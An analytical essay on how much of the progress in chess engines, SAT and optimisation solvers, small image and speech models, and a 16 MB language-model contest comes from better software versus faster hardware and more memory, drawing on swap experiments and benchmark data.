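Starting from Rebel on the Pentium, new hardware alone adds 274 points and Stockfish 8 alone adds about 535. Together they add 992, about 180 more than the sum of the separate gains. If the ratings are comparable, those 180 points come from combining a new engine with a fast computer, and belong to Christiano's third category. They also make any percentage split between hardware and software depend on which is changed first. Software accounts for 72% of the 992 points if the hardware is changed first, and 54% if the software is changed first.

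### Why the software share keeps changing

Hippke concluded that software explains about half of the progress over ten years and about 77% over 25. He attributed the difference to diminishing returns from hardware. Laskos measured these returns particularly clearly in the forum thread *Scaling at 2x nodes (or doubling time control)*. He had the engine Houdini 3 play against itself with twice as many nodes on one side, then repeated this at increasingly high node counts.

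| Nodes per move | Elo gain |
|---|---|
| 2,000 to 4,000 | 303 |
| 16,000 to 32,000 | 208 |
| 128,000 to 256,000 | 136 |
| 1 million to 2 million | 93 |
| 2 million to 4 million | 79 |
| 8 million to 16 million | 68 |

Laskos played 5,000 games at each of the lowest levels and about 1,000 at each of the highest. The last row took three days. As a rule of thumb, he suggested estimating the gain from a doubling by dividing 18,100 by the square of the natural logarithm of the nodes per move. At 2 million nodes, this gives 86 points.

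When an old chess engine runs on faster and faster computers, the first few doublings in speed help a great deal. After 25 years of hardware progress, though, each new doubling adds little, and better software accounts for more of newer engines' remaining lead.

The contrast between 50% and 77% exaggerates the change because hippke calculated the two shares differently. For Rebel, he divided the 274 points from hardware by the whole distance between the old engine on the old machine and the new engine on the new one. For Stockfish 3, he divided the 189 points from hardware by the gap between the two engines at equal compute, which leaves out the hardware gain. If the newer engine's lead over Stockfish 3 stays the same on the faster machine, the Rebel method gives a total of 189 + 379 = 568 points, and software accounts for 67% of it. The software share would then rise from 67% over eight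 years to 77% over 25 years, and the uncertainties in the Rebel result could easily account for that difference.

Diminishing returns also explain why estimates of the compute that software saves differ so much. Suppose programmers improve an engine by 300 points at every speed. On the Houdini figures, a user of the old version running at 2,000 nodes a move could make up those points by doubling the compute. At 2 million nodes, the user would need more than four doublings, or over 16 times the compute.

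Christiano judged from hippke's graphs that modern algorithms would have let someone win the 1995 computer chess championship with about one-fiftieth of the compute that the winner, Fritz, used. Modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by far more than a factor of 1,000, so hardware mattered more by this measure. He added that software looks far more important if the goal is to play at the level of 2015, because it is practically impossible to scale the old algorithms up that far.

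Hippke also found that Rebel at 16 million nodes a move played about as well as Stockfish 13 at 20,000, a factor of 800. This is compatible with Christiano's 50 because the two comparisons used different hardware and engines. Rebel was searching as many nodes as a modern laptop would in 21 seconds a move, high on the flat part of the curve, where extra nodes add little strength. Christiano's comparison was with Fritz on a 1995 machine. He also used Stockfish 8, while Stockfish 13 has a neural network for judging positions. A figure nearer 50 is a better estimate of how much modern software would have helped a chess programmer in 1995.

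A statistical analysis of past progress can hide this dependence on scale. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) attributes half or more of the improvement in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration to computing power. That share includes the changes to algorithms needed to use that power. Christiano would count those changes separately, so the result is compatible with a large contribution from software.

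As a chess engine searches more nodes, the gain from doubling its search first rises and then falls. Blass's *stockfish increasing returns with low nodes* reports that Stockfish gains only 40 points when its search doubles from 100 to 200 nodes, but 286 when it doubles from 3,125 to 6,250. At around 50 million nodes the gain is only 28, though that figure comes from just 100 games. With a few hundred nodes, an engine probably can't look far enough ahead for more search to help much. A researcher who tested only very slow machines could conclude that compute hardly matters in chess.

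The flat end of the curve is also poor evidence of a cap. Laskos fitted a formula to his results and added up the gains from all further doublings, which put a perfect player at about 4870 Elo. Another forum member did the same calculation with the rule of thumb and got between 4540 and 4590. Both formulas fit the measured range reasonably well, but their estimates for a perfect player differ by about 300 points.

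### How much memory matters

Hippke gave Stockfish 8 a gigabyte of memory at every speed, far more than a home computer had in 1994. An engine uses most of its memory for a hash table, which stores the results for positions it has already examined. Different orders of moves often lead to the same position, and the table saves the engine from searching it again.

The Stockfish project has measured how much playing strength the program loses with a smaller table. *Useful data*, a page on the project's wiki, gives results for Stockfish 15.1 in games with one minute or four minutes for each side, plus a little extra time for every move. The ratings are relative to the largest table tested at each time setting.

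| Hash table | One-minute games | Four-minute games |
|---|---|---|
| 256 MB | not tested | 0 |
| 64 MB | 0 | −1 |
| 16 MB | +1 | −21 |
| 4 MB | −22 | −52 |
| 1 MB | −48 | −95 |

Most of these figures could be off by about ten points either way. An engine loses almost no strength until its hash table starts to fill, and Stockfish's developers recommend keeping the table less than 30% full on average. Engines examine more positions in longer games and so need a larger table. Stockfish's official guidelines suggest 16 MB for ten-second games and 192 MB for three-minute games.

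A slow computer therefore needs only a small table. If a 486 examined 20 nodes a second for each of its 70 MIPS, it would examine about 250,000 positions in three minutes. At 16 bytes each, saving all of them would take 4 MB. A typical 486 might not have had much more than that to spare, and its table would have been fuller than the developers recommend. By the Stockfish figures, this would lower its rating by perhaps 20 to 50 points. Halving a 486's speed lowers it by 160, so memory for the hash table was probably a minor source of error in the 2020 experiment.

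Older measurements gave similar results. In *Effect of the Hash Table size*, Laskos reported that the engine Houdini 4 took about 33 minutes to search 100 positions to a fixed depth with a 256 MB hash table, and 53 minutes with a 4 MB one. He estimated from this that each doubling of an overfull table was worth about 11 points. In the same discussion, H. G. Muller told Maughan that with his own best method of choosing which entries to overwrite, a table 4,096 times smaller only doubled the search time.

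All of this assumes that the program fits in memory. One commenter on Christiano's post claimed that the neural network in later versions of Stockfish needs more RAM than a 1997 computer had. If so, the table of four combinations has no rating for Stockfish 13 on the Pentium (the lower left cell) because the program can't run there.

Memory matters in chess mainly because an engine needs enough of it to run. Even a large increase beyond that adds only a few dozen rating points. An experiment that keeps RAM constant will therefore get the strength of a small conventional engine about right, but it may give a rating to a neural engine that the old computer could not have loaded.

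### Knowledge worked out on other machines

A new engine on an old computer may benefit from calculations that the old computer could never have done. Endgame tables are the simplest example. Tables covering every position with up to seven pieces take up 140 terabytes, and hippke put their value at around 50 points. Stockfish's developers tested tables for up to six pieces and found a gain of about 15 points for versions 6 to 11, falling to 3 points for version 15. In Uski's *Brand-new Stockfish tablebase test*, Stockfish 17.1 scored about one point better with the tables than without them over 50,000 games, which is within the margin of error. Leaving the tables out of a swap experiment makes little difference.

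Neural networks matter more. Since version 12, in 2020, Stockfish has judged positions with a small network instead of hand-written rules. Its developers trained the network on modern computers, and the user's machine only has to run it. Marco Meloni, an amateur programmer, measured the network's benefit in Stockfish 13 in *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes*, which draws on more than 110,000 games. Below about 700 or 800 nodes a move, the network gave no advantage over the old rules. At very high node counts, Stockfish with the network needed only a sixteenth of the nodes to play as well as it did without it. At 64 million nodes a move, the network added about 100 points, but only 50 to 60 in practice because Stockfish examined nodes about half as fast with it.

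Leela relies even more on its training. Meloni rated it above 2200 when it examined only one node per move and so considered none of the opponent's replies. Matches in *Leela vs Stockfish* suggest that Leela at one node is about as strong as Stockfish 10 at 4,500 nodes. Almost all of that strength comes from games Leela played against itself during training. Running its network once takes much more computation than examining one node in Stockfish, so the 4,500-to-1 ratio in nodes does not measure a saving in compute.

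Whether to count a trained network as software progress depends on the purpose. Someone asking what existing computers could do with a better program should include it, because users can copy a trained network like any other file. Christiano was trying to measure the returns to human research, so he wanted to exclude it and preferred Stockfish 8, which has no network. Even Stockfish 8 is partly a product of modern computing power, since Stockfish's developers decide which changes to keep by playing thousands of test games on modern computers. A programmer in 1994 could have run Stockfish 8 but would not have had the computing power for the testing that went into it.

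### Tests with engines from 2025 and 2026

Chess enthusiasts have repeated parts of the experiment with newer engines. In *new stockfish with 10n nodes per move against stockfish1.9.1*, Uri Blass proposed a series of matches between Stockfish 17.1, from 2025, and a version from 2010. John Kominek, who collected data for the comparison, projected an even match between the new version at 10,000 nodes per move and the old one at 10 million. As the node counts increase, the new version does better against the old one, even though the old one's advantage in nodes also grows.

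Kominek, in *tests of stockfish1.9.1 against new stockfish with a single core*, gives two more comparisons. The new version at roughly 8,000 nodes a move matches the old one at 4 million, a factor of about 500. At roughly 30,000 nodes, it matches the old one at 256 million, a factor of about 8,000. He estimated these figures from a graph because direct tests at 256 million nodes a move would take too long. Each node also takes more compute in the newer version, so the saving in compute is smaller than these factors. But that can't explain why the factor becomes 16 times as large when the new engine searches about four times as many nodes.

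The developers' own tests of Stockfish 14 (2021) and Stockfish 17 (2024) show the same tendency. In ten-second games, Stockfish 14 needed about six times as long to play as well as Stockfish 17. In one-minute games, it still lost with eight times as long, the most the testers gave it, and extrapolation suggests it would have needed about 16 times as long.

Measured in Elo, the trend appears to reverse. Computer Chess Index (2026) rates ten years of Stockfish versions on one 2.7 GHz processor. From version 8 to version 18, which came out in January 2026, the rating rose by 521 points in eight-second games but only 348 in one-minute games. Strong engines with plenty of time draw most of their games, which keeps their ratings close together. But a weaker engine gains so little from each doubling of compute that closing even a small rating gap takes an enormous amount of compute. Claims that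 software gains in chess are shrinking or growing therefore mean little unless they specify the unit.

The choice of opening positions also affects Elo differences. In one-minute games at equal speed, Stockfish 17 led Stockfish 14 by 164 points with one set of openings and by 72 with another. The ratio of thinking times at which two engines play equally well depends less on the openings, and Stockfish's developers recommend using it to express the gap between two versions.

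This may also account for a disagreement about how much extra speed now helps. Blass (2026), in *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, says that doubling an engine's speed used to add around 70 points and now adds almost nothing to the best engines. Yet when Pohl, who maintains another rating list, increased the engine Torch 3's time by 30% in February 2025, its rating rose by 20 points. Pohl uses openings that give one side an early advantage, so that fewer games end in draws.

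The newest ratings also confirm that developers' tests tend to overstate gains. Stockfish's developers promised up to 20 points over the previous version in their release announcement for Stockfish 17.1, reproduced in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20250330-1144* (2025). On the Computer Chess Index, the gain was between 2 and 10 points.

### Whether chess is a fair example

Several readers of Christiano's post doubted that chess could show much about AI in general. One argued that researchers choose chess because its progress has been slow and easy to measure, which selects for a field without breakthroughs. Engines had improved through a long series of small, chess-specific tricks. The reader wrote that in some other fields a single paper had cut the compute needed by 20 orders of magnitude, while in others almost all the progress had come from hardware.

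Christiano replied that machine learning also progresses by slowly accumulating small tricks. He knew of very few cases in which a huge breakthrough had come after people already cared about a problem, and asked for examples. He agreed that fields differ, and offered similar prizes for studies of other problems, such as factoring large numbers. He argued that if doubling research effort doubles performance in several unrelated fields, this is at least some evidence about neural networks. Another reader mentioned a swap experiment on programs that solve logic problems.

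A reader familiar with Go raised a harder problem for the swap design. KataGo, a neural Go engine, reaches a strong amateur rank on one processor core while considering a single line of play. Older engines can't reach that rank even on a large cluster of computers, so no amount of old hardware would let them match KataGo, and Christiano's second match would have no result. The reader also thought little of KataGo's strength came from new ideas. Its search methods are much older, and the large improvement came when hardware became fast enough to train big networks. A swap experiment would count that improvement as software, because the trained network is part of the program.

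## Repeating the swap for logic solvers, image recognition and speech

SAT solvers avoid most of the trouble that trained networks cause in chess and Go, because they do nearly all their calculation on the user's own machine. A SAT solver takes a logical formula with true-or-false variables and either finds values that make it true or proves that none exist. For example, engineers check a chip design by giving the solver a formula that can be true only if the circuit sometimes gives a wrong answer.

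### SAT solvers on a 1999 and a 2019 computer

In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) tested three solvers dating from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019 on two computers. The older computer was a 1999 Pentium III running at 467 MHz with 1.5 GB of RAM, and the newer one, from 2019, had Intel Xeon processors and 128 GB of RAM. Each solver had 900 seconds for each of 200 problems. The combined rows count every problem solved by at least one of the three solvers from the same period.

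| Solver | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Old solvers combined | 87 | 124 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |
| New solvers combined | 124 | 198 |

The new solvers on the old computer and the old solvers on the new computer each solved 124 problems in total. Individually, the new solvers averaged 94 problems, compared with 80 for the old ones. Fichte and his co-authors concluded that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which compares rates of progress across several fields, summarises the experiment similarly.

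Software and hardware tie when each changes alone, but they also interact strongly. The best new solver beat the best old one by 33 problems on the old computer (106 to 73) and by 102 on the new one (195 to 93). In the combined rows, which start from 87 problems, new software or new hardware alone adds 37, while the two together add 111, so a third of the total gain appears only when both change. The interaction might have been larger still on a harder set of problems, since the new solvers on the new computer had almost nothing left to solve.

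One possible reason is that programmers tune new solvers for new processors. MapleSat19 was the best of the six solvers on the 2019 computer but the worst of the new ones on the 1999 computer. Fichte and colleagues suspect that its data structures and its tuning for modern hardware were partly responsible.

Tuning can't be the whole explanation, though. Until the late 1990s, a typical solver guessed the variables' values one at a time and went back to change a guess when it reached a contradiction. Later solvers also work out which guesses caused the contradiction and add a rule that forbids the combination, so they don't repeat the mistake elsewhere. The computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote versions of both methods in the same plain style, without hardware tricks. With the same preparatory step, his version of the older method solved 4 problems on the 1999 computer and his version of the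 newer one solved 31. On the 2019 computer, they solved 45 and 104. The newer method's lead still grew, from 27 problems to 59.

The value of new hardware also depends heavily on the solver. Grasp solved only three more problems on the 2019 computer, while siege solved 56 more. A researcher who could find only Grasp would have concluded that twenty years of hardware progress made almost no difference.

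### Problems too large for the old computer

Fichte's group considered problems from the SAT competitions of 2002 to 2019, but thought some of the newer problems were too large for an old computer to run. It chose a set built from competitions in 2009 and 2012 instead. It also limited every run on both computers to 512 MB of memory, because Intel machines of around 2002 rarely had more. The Xeon's 128 GB therefore did not affect the result.

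The old computer needed about 1 GB of RAM to run modern operating systems and solvers, so the group ruled out an older Pentium II, whose cache worked with no more than 512 MB.

These choices were sensible for a fair comparison, but they removed most of the cases in which memory could have mattered. Giving some solvers 1 GB barely changed the results, but this isn't good evidence that memory is unimportant, because the problems had been selected to fit in memory. The experiment measures the value of faster processors and can't show at what point memory becomes the limit.

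*The SAT Museum* (Biere, Fleury and colleagues, 2023), a later project, gives some idea of what was missing. It collected solvers from 1992 to 2022 and ran them all on one type of computer, with up to 127 GB of memory and 5,000 seconds per problem. The results tables, in *The Art of Igniting the SAT Revolution* (2023), include memory use, apparently in megabytes. On problems from the 2002 competition, the 2021 version of a solver called Kissat used about 30 MB on average and at most 284 MB. On problems from 2022, it used about 530 MB on average and at most 8,560 MB. Many of the 2022 problems would have fitted within 512 MB, but the one that used the most memory would have needed nearly 17 times as much.

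New software isn't always the hungrier. On one of the 2022 problems, Grasp used about 84 GB, almost ten times Kissat's largest figure.

The choice of problems also changes the apparent software gain. Of the 2011 competition's 300 problems, Kissat solved 245 and Grasp 35, a ratio of seven. Of the 400 problems from 2022, Kissat solved 284 and Grasp 7, a ratio of about 40. All of these runs used the same hardware. Some old solvers also have fixed limits on input length. The SAT Museum's curators repaired several of these, but siege still stopped without an answer on 102 of the 2022 problems before its time ran out.

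Biere and colleagues acknowledge that they all take part in the SAT competitions or help run them, and so have an interest in showing that solvers improve. Developers also test new solvers on problems from earlier competitions, which favours recent programs. To reduce this bias, Biere and colleagues used six sets of problems from two decades, and newer solvers did better on all of them.

### Optimisation solvers

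Linear programming finds the cheapest plan that meets a list of requirements. A plan might set how much of each product a factory should make. The cost and the requirements must be written as weighted sums of the quantities in the plan. In mixed-integer programming, some of those quantities must also be whole numbers, such as the number of lorries to send.

In *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022) compared the best solvers of around 2001 with the best of 2020. On a modern computer, the 2020 solvers were about 9 times faster at linear problems and 50 times faster at mixed-integer ones. To measure the effect of hardware separately, they ran a piece of solver code that had apparently not changed in those years on an 870 MHz Pentium III and a recent desktop. The desktop was about 20 times faster, or 10 times when its other processor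 cores were busy.

This also helps explain the SAT results. Allowing for the different clock speeds, Fichte's two computers probably differ in speed by a factor of 20 to 30, so the old Pentium could do about as much work in 900 seconds as the new computer does in 30 to 45. Much of the software gain that seemed to need new hardware may have needed only more running time. Both computers had the same memory limit, so the new solvers might have solved nearly as many problems on the Pentium if allowed five to eight hours for each.

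Koch's group could not complete the swap because none of the new solvers ran on a 32-bit computer from 2001. It multiplied the two factors instead, which gives total speed-ups of about 180 times for linear problems and 1,000 times for mixed-integer ones. This assumes that the software gain would be the same on the old computer.

Mixed-integer programming may show the opposite of the SAT result. A solver first ignores the whole-number requirement. If the best plan then uses 2.5 lorries, it splits the problem into one branch with at most two lorries and another with at least three, and it may have to keep splitting many more times. Newer methods mostly work by avoiding branches. On one problem, they cut the number of branches from 687,056 to 915. The new solvers finished 25 of 339 problems without any branching, while the old ones finished two. But extra processor cores help mainly by working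 on many branches at once, so better software leaves less for them to do. Koch and colleagues think that hardware and algorithms used to reinforce each other more than they do now.

The averages also hide large differences between problems. One problem took the old solvers on the Pentium more than 32 hours and the new solvers on the desktop less than three seconds, a speed-up of about 44,000. Hardware accounts for a factor of roughly 20, which would leave about 2,000 for software. On another problem the total speed-up was 33, and the old and new solvers took about the same time when both ran on the desktop. The software gain of 43,000 that the US President's science advisers reported came from one planning problem, so it could likewise be accurate but far from typical.

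### Scoring what the old software cannot solve

The figure of 50 for mixed-integer solvers covers only problems that both generations could finish within 24 hours. In the newest collection, 149 of the 240 problems were too hard for any old solver to finish in a day, even on the modern desktop. The new solvers took 104 seconds on average for these.

Researchers often include problems that time out by counting them as solved exactly at the time limit. Some instead multiply the limit by 10 or 100 as a penalty. Koch's group tried each method on the same collection to see how the average speed-up would change.

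| A timeout counts as | One-hour limit | 24-hour limit |
|---|---|---|
| the time limit | 37 | 335 |
| 10 times the limit | 226 | 1,647 |
| 100 times the limit | 1,374 | 8,125 |

The solvers and the computer are the same in every cell, yet the largest figure is about 220 times the smallest. Most of the range comes from two arbitrary choices by the experimenter. The group therefore reported the 50-fold speed-up for problems that both generations could solve, and separately reported the number of problems that only the new solvers could solve.

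Treating a run that timed out as if it had finished at the time limit can also understate progress, because the old solver might have needed years. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) makes this point about an earlier series of measurements, which found that for 21 years solvers improved faster than Moore's law, the historical rate of progress in computer chips. It adds that the head of a solver company had designed the benchmark and had an incentive to show large gains.

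Giving the old solvers more time would not have helped much, because running them for 24 hours instead of two solved only 14 more problems. For mixed-integer problems, then, the new methods could solve problems that the old ones would not have solved in any practical amount of time.

In linear programming, by contrast, the old solvers could eventually finish every test problem that the new ones could, given enough time and memory. Memory was often the obstacle. Koch and colleagues note in slides about the study that the old solvers could use no more than 4 GB, the 32-bit limit that hippke had mentioned.

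The linear problem zib03 shows what happens when a program barely fits in memory. It has 29 million variables, and the only suitable methods needed about 256 GB. No solver could handle it when it became public in January 2008. In April 2009, Christian Bliek solved it with a version of the program that kept much of its data on disk. This took 139 days, at 56 hours per round of calculation. A later computer with 2 TB of RAM and 88 processor cores finished in 16.5 hours, using a tenth of its memory. Both software and hardware had changed by then, so the 200-fold speed-up doesn't show how much the extra memory helped by itself.

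Progress has continued since 2020, the last year in Koch's comparison. According to *An overview of mathematical programming solvers*, several solvers that Chinese companies have launched since 2019 now rank among the best in public benchmarks.

### Image recognition in a few hundred kilobytes

Images were one of the two fields that hippke named. The best-known measurement of past progress concerns AlexNet, a neural network that won the 2012 contest on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* found that by 2019 developers could train a network to the same accuracy with 44 times less compute, which means the compute needed halved about every 15 months. This figure does not cover the compute or memory needed to run the finished network, which matter more for an old machine.

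Microcontrollers, the cheap single-chip computers in household appliances and sensors, provide better evidence on this. Many have a few hundred kilobytes of working memory, less than an Atari ST, plus a megabyte or two of permanent storage for the program. *MCUNet* (2020) describes a method that designs the neural network together with the software that runs it. That software alone cut peak memory use by a factor of 3.4 compared with existing packages, which left room for a larger network.

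*MCUNetV2* (2021) saves more memory by running the early stages of an image network on one patch of the picture at a time and reusing the space. Those stages produce far more intermediate data than the later ones, so a program that processes the whole picture at once needs the most memory during them. Working in patches repeats some calculations because neighbouring patches overlap, but far fewer than Williams's general method for trading time for memory.

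In the ImageNet test, a program must choose the right label for a photograph from 1,000 possibilities. The 2020 figures below come from subtracting the improvements reported in the second study.

| Working memory and storage | 2020 software | 2021 software |
|---|---|---|
| 256 KB and 1 MB | 60.3% | 64.9% |
| 512 KB and 2 MB | 68.5% | 71.8% |

(The first study's best result was 70.7%, but that network stored its values at lower precision, so it isn't directly comparable.)

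This comparison repeats the swap on a small scale, varying memory instead of the whole machine. A year of software progress added 4.6 points on the smaller chip and 3.3 on the larger one, so software helped more where memory was tighter, unlike in SAT solving. The difference is small, and may only reflect that points are harder to gain at higher scores. Doubling both kinds of memory added 8.2 points with the older software and 6.9 with the newer, more than the year of software progress did.

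According to the review *Tiny Machine Learning* (2024), the network that scored 64.9% needs 196 KB of working memory and about 1 MB of storage, and the right label is among its first five choices 86.2% of the time. AlexNet scored about 80% on that measure, and its 60 million values take up roughly 240 MB at the usual four bytes each. The smaller network is therefore more accurate than AlexNet and takes up about 200 times less space.

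A typical home computer of 1994 had room for the network, which performs 119 million multiplications per picture, each followed by an addition. If a 100 MHz 486 took about 25 clock cycles for each pair, it would label a photograph in half a minute. An Atari ST, which needs roughly 80 cycles for each pair, would take about 20 minutes, if it had enough storage for the network. These are estimates, and training the network required modern computers and a large modern collection of photographs. Still, they suggest that a 1994 computer had enough memory and speed to recognise objects in single photographs with the trained network, though not in live video.

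Easier tasks need even less memory. The same method can tell whether a photograph contains a person with over 90% accuracy using 32 KB of working memory, so it can run on a chip that cost $1.60 in 2021.

The industry group MLCommons runs a benchmark for such devices called MLPerf Tiny. Its networks are typically smaller than 100 KB (MLCommons, 2025). MLCommons says the chips usually run at 10 to 250 MHz and need less than 50 milliwatts. The benchmark supplies the networks and measures how quickly and efficiently each device runs them, so it doesn't show how accurate a better network could be. Software still affects the scores. *Tiny AI Benchmark Matches Up MCUs* (Byrne) describes how software from the company Plumerai speeds up networks in one round of the benchmark.

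Energy may be the tightest limit at this scale. In the July 2026 results, the French chip designer ASYGN (2026) claims a record of 22.2 microjoules for deciding whether a picture contains a person. It says a coin-sized battery could power one decision a second for more than three years. The decisions alone would use about 2,100 of the battery's 2,400 joules in three years, leaving very little for a camera.

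### Spoken commands and dictation

Small chips can also recognise spoken commands. *MCUNet* reports 91% accuracy on Speech Commands, a set of short single-word recordings, at ten decisions a second on a microcontroller. Such systems are now cheap consumer goods. derekmolloy.ie's *From TinyML to Tiny Language Models* (2026) describes a €35 board that recognises keywords without an internet connection.

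Listening for a single wake word, such as a voice assistant's name, takes less computation. The chip maker Syntiant (2025) reports that its NDP120 is busy only 2% of the time when it does this at 50 MHz. It therefore uses a million clock cycles a second, an eighth of what an Atari ST has. But the NDP120 is built for neural networks and can do much more in each cycle, so an ST couldn't necessarily do the same job.

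Dictation is far harder than recognising commands, because the speaker may use any of tens of thousands of words and runs them together. The smallest version of Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022, has 39 million values. Even at one byte each, they take up about 39 MB, which is roughly 400 times as much as a typical MLPerf Tiny network and too much for the RAM of an ordinary home computer from 1994. But by 1997, dictation software was on sale for home computers with a few tens of megabytes of RAM, so Whisper's size doesn't prove that dictation needs that much memory. The 1997 programs made more mistakes than Whisper and usually had to adapt to one person's voice.

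### A swap experiment for images or speech

None of these image and speech results covers all four combinations of old and new software and hardware. An experimenter could start with settings like these to test all four.

| Choice | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Read handwritten digits | Take dictation |
| Pass mark | 98% of digits correct | No more than one word in ten wrong |
| Machines | Desktops from 1994 and 2026 | Desktops from 1997 and 2026 |
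| Memory limit | 8 MB on both | 32 MB on both |
| Time limit | 1 second, 1 minute and 1 hour per digit | 1, 10 and 100 times the length of the recording |
| Calculated beforehand | First anything, then only what a 1994 computer could train in a month | First anything, then only what a 1997 computer could train in a month |

The old software must be able to reach the pass mark on at least one of the machines. Sorting photographs into 1,000 kinds of object would be a poor test, because 1994 programs would probably fail on a computer of any speed, leaving one of the comparisons without a result, as with KataGo. Reading digits or taking dictation would suit better, since programs of the 1990s could already do both fairly well.

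Each program should also run a third time, on the new machine without the memory limit. Comparing the old machine with the restricted new one shows how much the extra speed helps, and removing the restriction shows how much the extra memory helps. The SAT experiment made only the first comparison. Several time limits are necessary because a single one can determine the result, as it did for Koch's group.

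As in chess, the two rules on advance calculation separate what the old machine could have run from what people of the time could have made themselves. Training data also needs a rule, because a modern recogniser may owe much of its accuracy to recordings that nobody had collected in 1997. The experimenter should therefore also retrain it on the old program's recordings.

Some programs and recordings will not fit in memory. Image programs normally shrink every picture to the same size, so either all the pictures fit or none do. If none do, the new program scores zero on that machine, and the experimenter should also enter the most accurate program that does fit. Otherwise the result would show only that the new program was too big. A speech program may run out of memory on long recordings but not on short ones. Suppose it transcribes 60 of 100 recordings well enough, runs out of time on 15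 and runs out of memory on 25. Its score is 60%. Dropping the 25 that didn't fit would raise the score to 80% and hide the memory failures from readers.

Runs that fail for lack of memory should not receive an invented running time either, because the size of that penalty would determine the speed-up. It is more useful to run those recordings on the new machine without a memory limit and publish how much memory each one needed. Some will exceed the limit only slightly. In one of *MCUNetV2*'s comparisons, an older network for finding objects in pictures needed 519 KB on a chip with 512 KB.

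## Measuring what more memory buys

Anyone can calculate in advance whether a large language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, will fit in memory, because almost all the memory it uses holds either the trained network or a record of the text so far.

### What fills the memory

The trained network consists of its adjustable values, called parameters or weights. The memory they take up is

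bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model with 8 billion parameters at 4 bits each takes 4 GB, almost all the memory a 32-bit computer can use. At 16 bits per parameter, a common precision for training, the same model takes 16 GB.

The record of the text grows as the text gets longer. Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, each layer of the network calculates two lists of numbers that it will need again for later tokens, and the program keeps them in a cache to avoid repeating the work. The cache takes up

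bytes = tokens × 2 × layers × numbers per list × bytes per number

For each token, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B caches two lists of 1,024 numbers in each of its 32 layers. At two bytes per number, each token adds about 131 KB. A text of 8,000 tokens needs about 1 GB, and the longest text the model accepts, 131,072 tokens, needs about 17 GB. With long texts, the cache can take more memory than the weights.

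### How a shortage of RAM becomes waiting time

A chess engine with a small hash table loses only a little strength, but an ordinary language model with 4 GB of weights must read all of them from memory for every token it writes. If the memory supplies 100 GB a second, the model can write at most 25 tokens a second, however fast the processor is.

If the RAM is too small to hold the weights, the program can leave them on a disk and read them in portions. This produces the same answer, but more slowly. A disk that supplies 0.5 GB a second takes 8 seconds per token, so a 300-token answer that would take 12 seconds from RAM would take 40 minutes from the disk.

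Under the 4 GB limit, the 1994 desktop could in principle run the same model, but not quickly. If it had enough hard drives to hold the weights and cache, and they supplied a total of 2 MB a second, reading the weights for one token would take about 33 minutes. The arithmetic would take equally long on a 100 MHz 486 that needs 25 cycles for each multiplication and addition. If the machine could read and calculate at the same time, it would finish the 300 tokens in about a week.

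Some methods relax the limit on speed without making the weights take up less space. A program that serves many users at once can fetch each weight once for all of them, and some models use only a fraction of their weights for each token.

### A contest with a 16 MB limit

The formulas show how much memory a given model needs, but not how good a model of a given size could be. People can find that out only by trying to improve models of that size. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI organised a large attempt to do this, a public contest called Parameter Golf.

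OpenAI limited each contest entry to 16 MB for the weights and training code together, and to ten minutes of training on eight H100s, which are Nvidia data-centre processors. Everyone had to use the same training and test text from FineWeb, a collection of web pages. The contest opened on 18 March and was due to close on 30 April, but the organisers accepted entries until the next afternoon.

The score measured how well the model predicted the test text. If the model gave a probability *p* to the token that came next, that token added −log₂ *p* bits to the total. A probability of 1 adds nothing, 0.5 adds one bit, and 0.01 adds about 6.6 bits. The score is the total number of bits divided by the number of bytes in the text, so lower is better. A program that treated all 256 possible bytes as equally likely would score 8 bits per byte.

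OpenAI's starting model scored 1.2244. CodeSOTA, a website that tracks AI results, lists 1.0565 as the final record, an improvement of almost 14%. OpenAI's own leaderboard has the same record, with an average of 1.05651 over three training runs. The organisers added it on 4 May, after an audit of 192 late entries that one of them, cocohearts (2026), describes in *Update leaderboard with May 1 audited rows*. codemath3000 (2026), who submitted the entry, reports a standard deviation of 0.00036 between runs and a file size of 15.95 MB.

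Another participant objected that codemath3000 had submitted six variants just before the deadline and kept only the best. The next-best accepted score is 1.0576, so the dispute affects only the third decimal place.

The record entry would not run well on every machine with 16 MB free. The contest limited the size of the file, but the eight processors running it had about 640 GB of fast memory. The contest also allowed ten minutes for the test on those processors, and the best entries used most of that time.

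The two models also write visibly different text. *Parameter Golf*, a participant's account by leon2k2k2k, prints samples from the starting model and from one that scored 1.06. The first often breaks down into long strings of one repeated letter. The second writes mostly plausible sentences about insurance and court cases, but neither model could multiply 15 by 13.

### Which techniques worked

The leaderboard shows when the main gains came. Most rows combine several changes, so you can't attribute a fall in the score only to the change listed in the last column.

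| Date in 2026 | Record | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 18 March | 1.2244 | Starting model |
| 19 March | 1.1925 | More of the preceding text for each prediction |
| 20 March | 1.1502 | Weights at 6 bits; 11 layers instead of 9 |
| 23 March | 1.1194 | Further training on test text already scored |
| 1 April | 1.0979 | 4,096 kinds of token instead of 1,024 |
| 5 April | 1.0856 | 8,192 kinds of token; some layers run repeatedly |
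| 19 April | 1.0678 | Separate markers for capital letters |
| 1 May | 1.0565 | Final record |

The most direct way to save memory was quantisation, which means storing each weight in fewer bits. *Parameter Golf* (Paudel and Sheshappanavar, 2026), a later analysis of the contest, reports that going from 8 bits to 6 freed about 4 MB. Participants used the space to add two layers and widen every layer. They also simulated the rounding during training so that the network could adjust to it.

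The capital-letter markers saved space in the vocabulary, the list of tokens the model can read and write. Earlier vocabularies had separate entries for "the", "The" and "THE". With the markers, one entry could cover all three.

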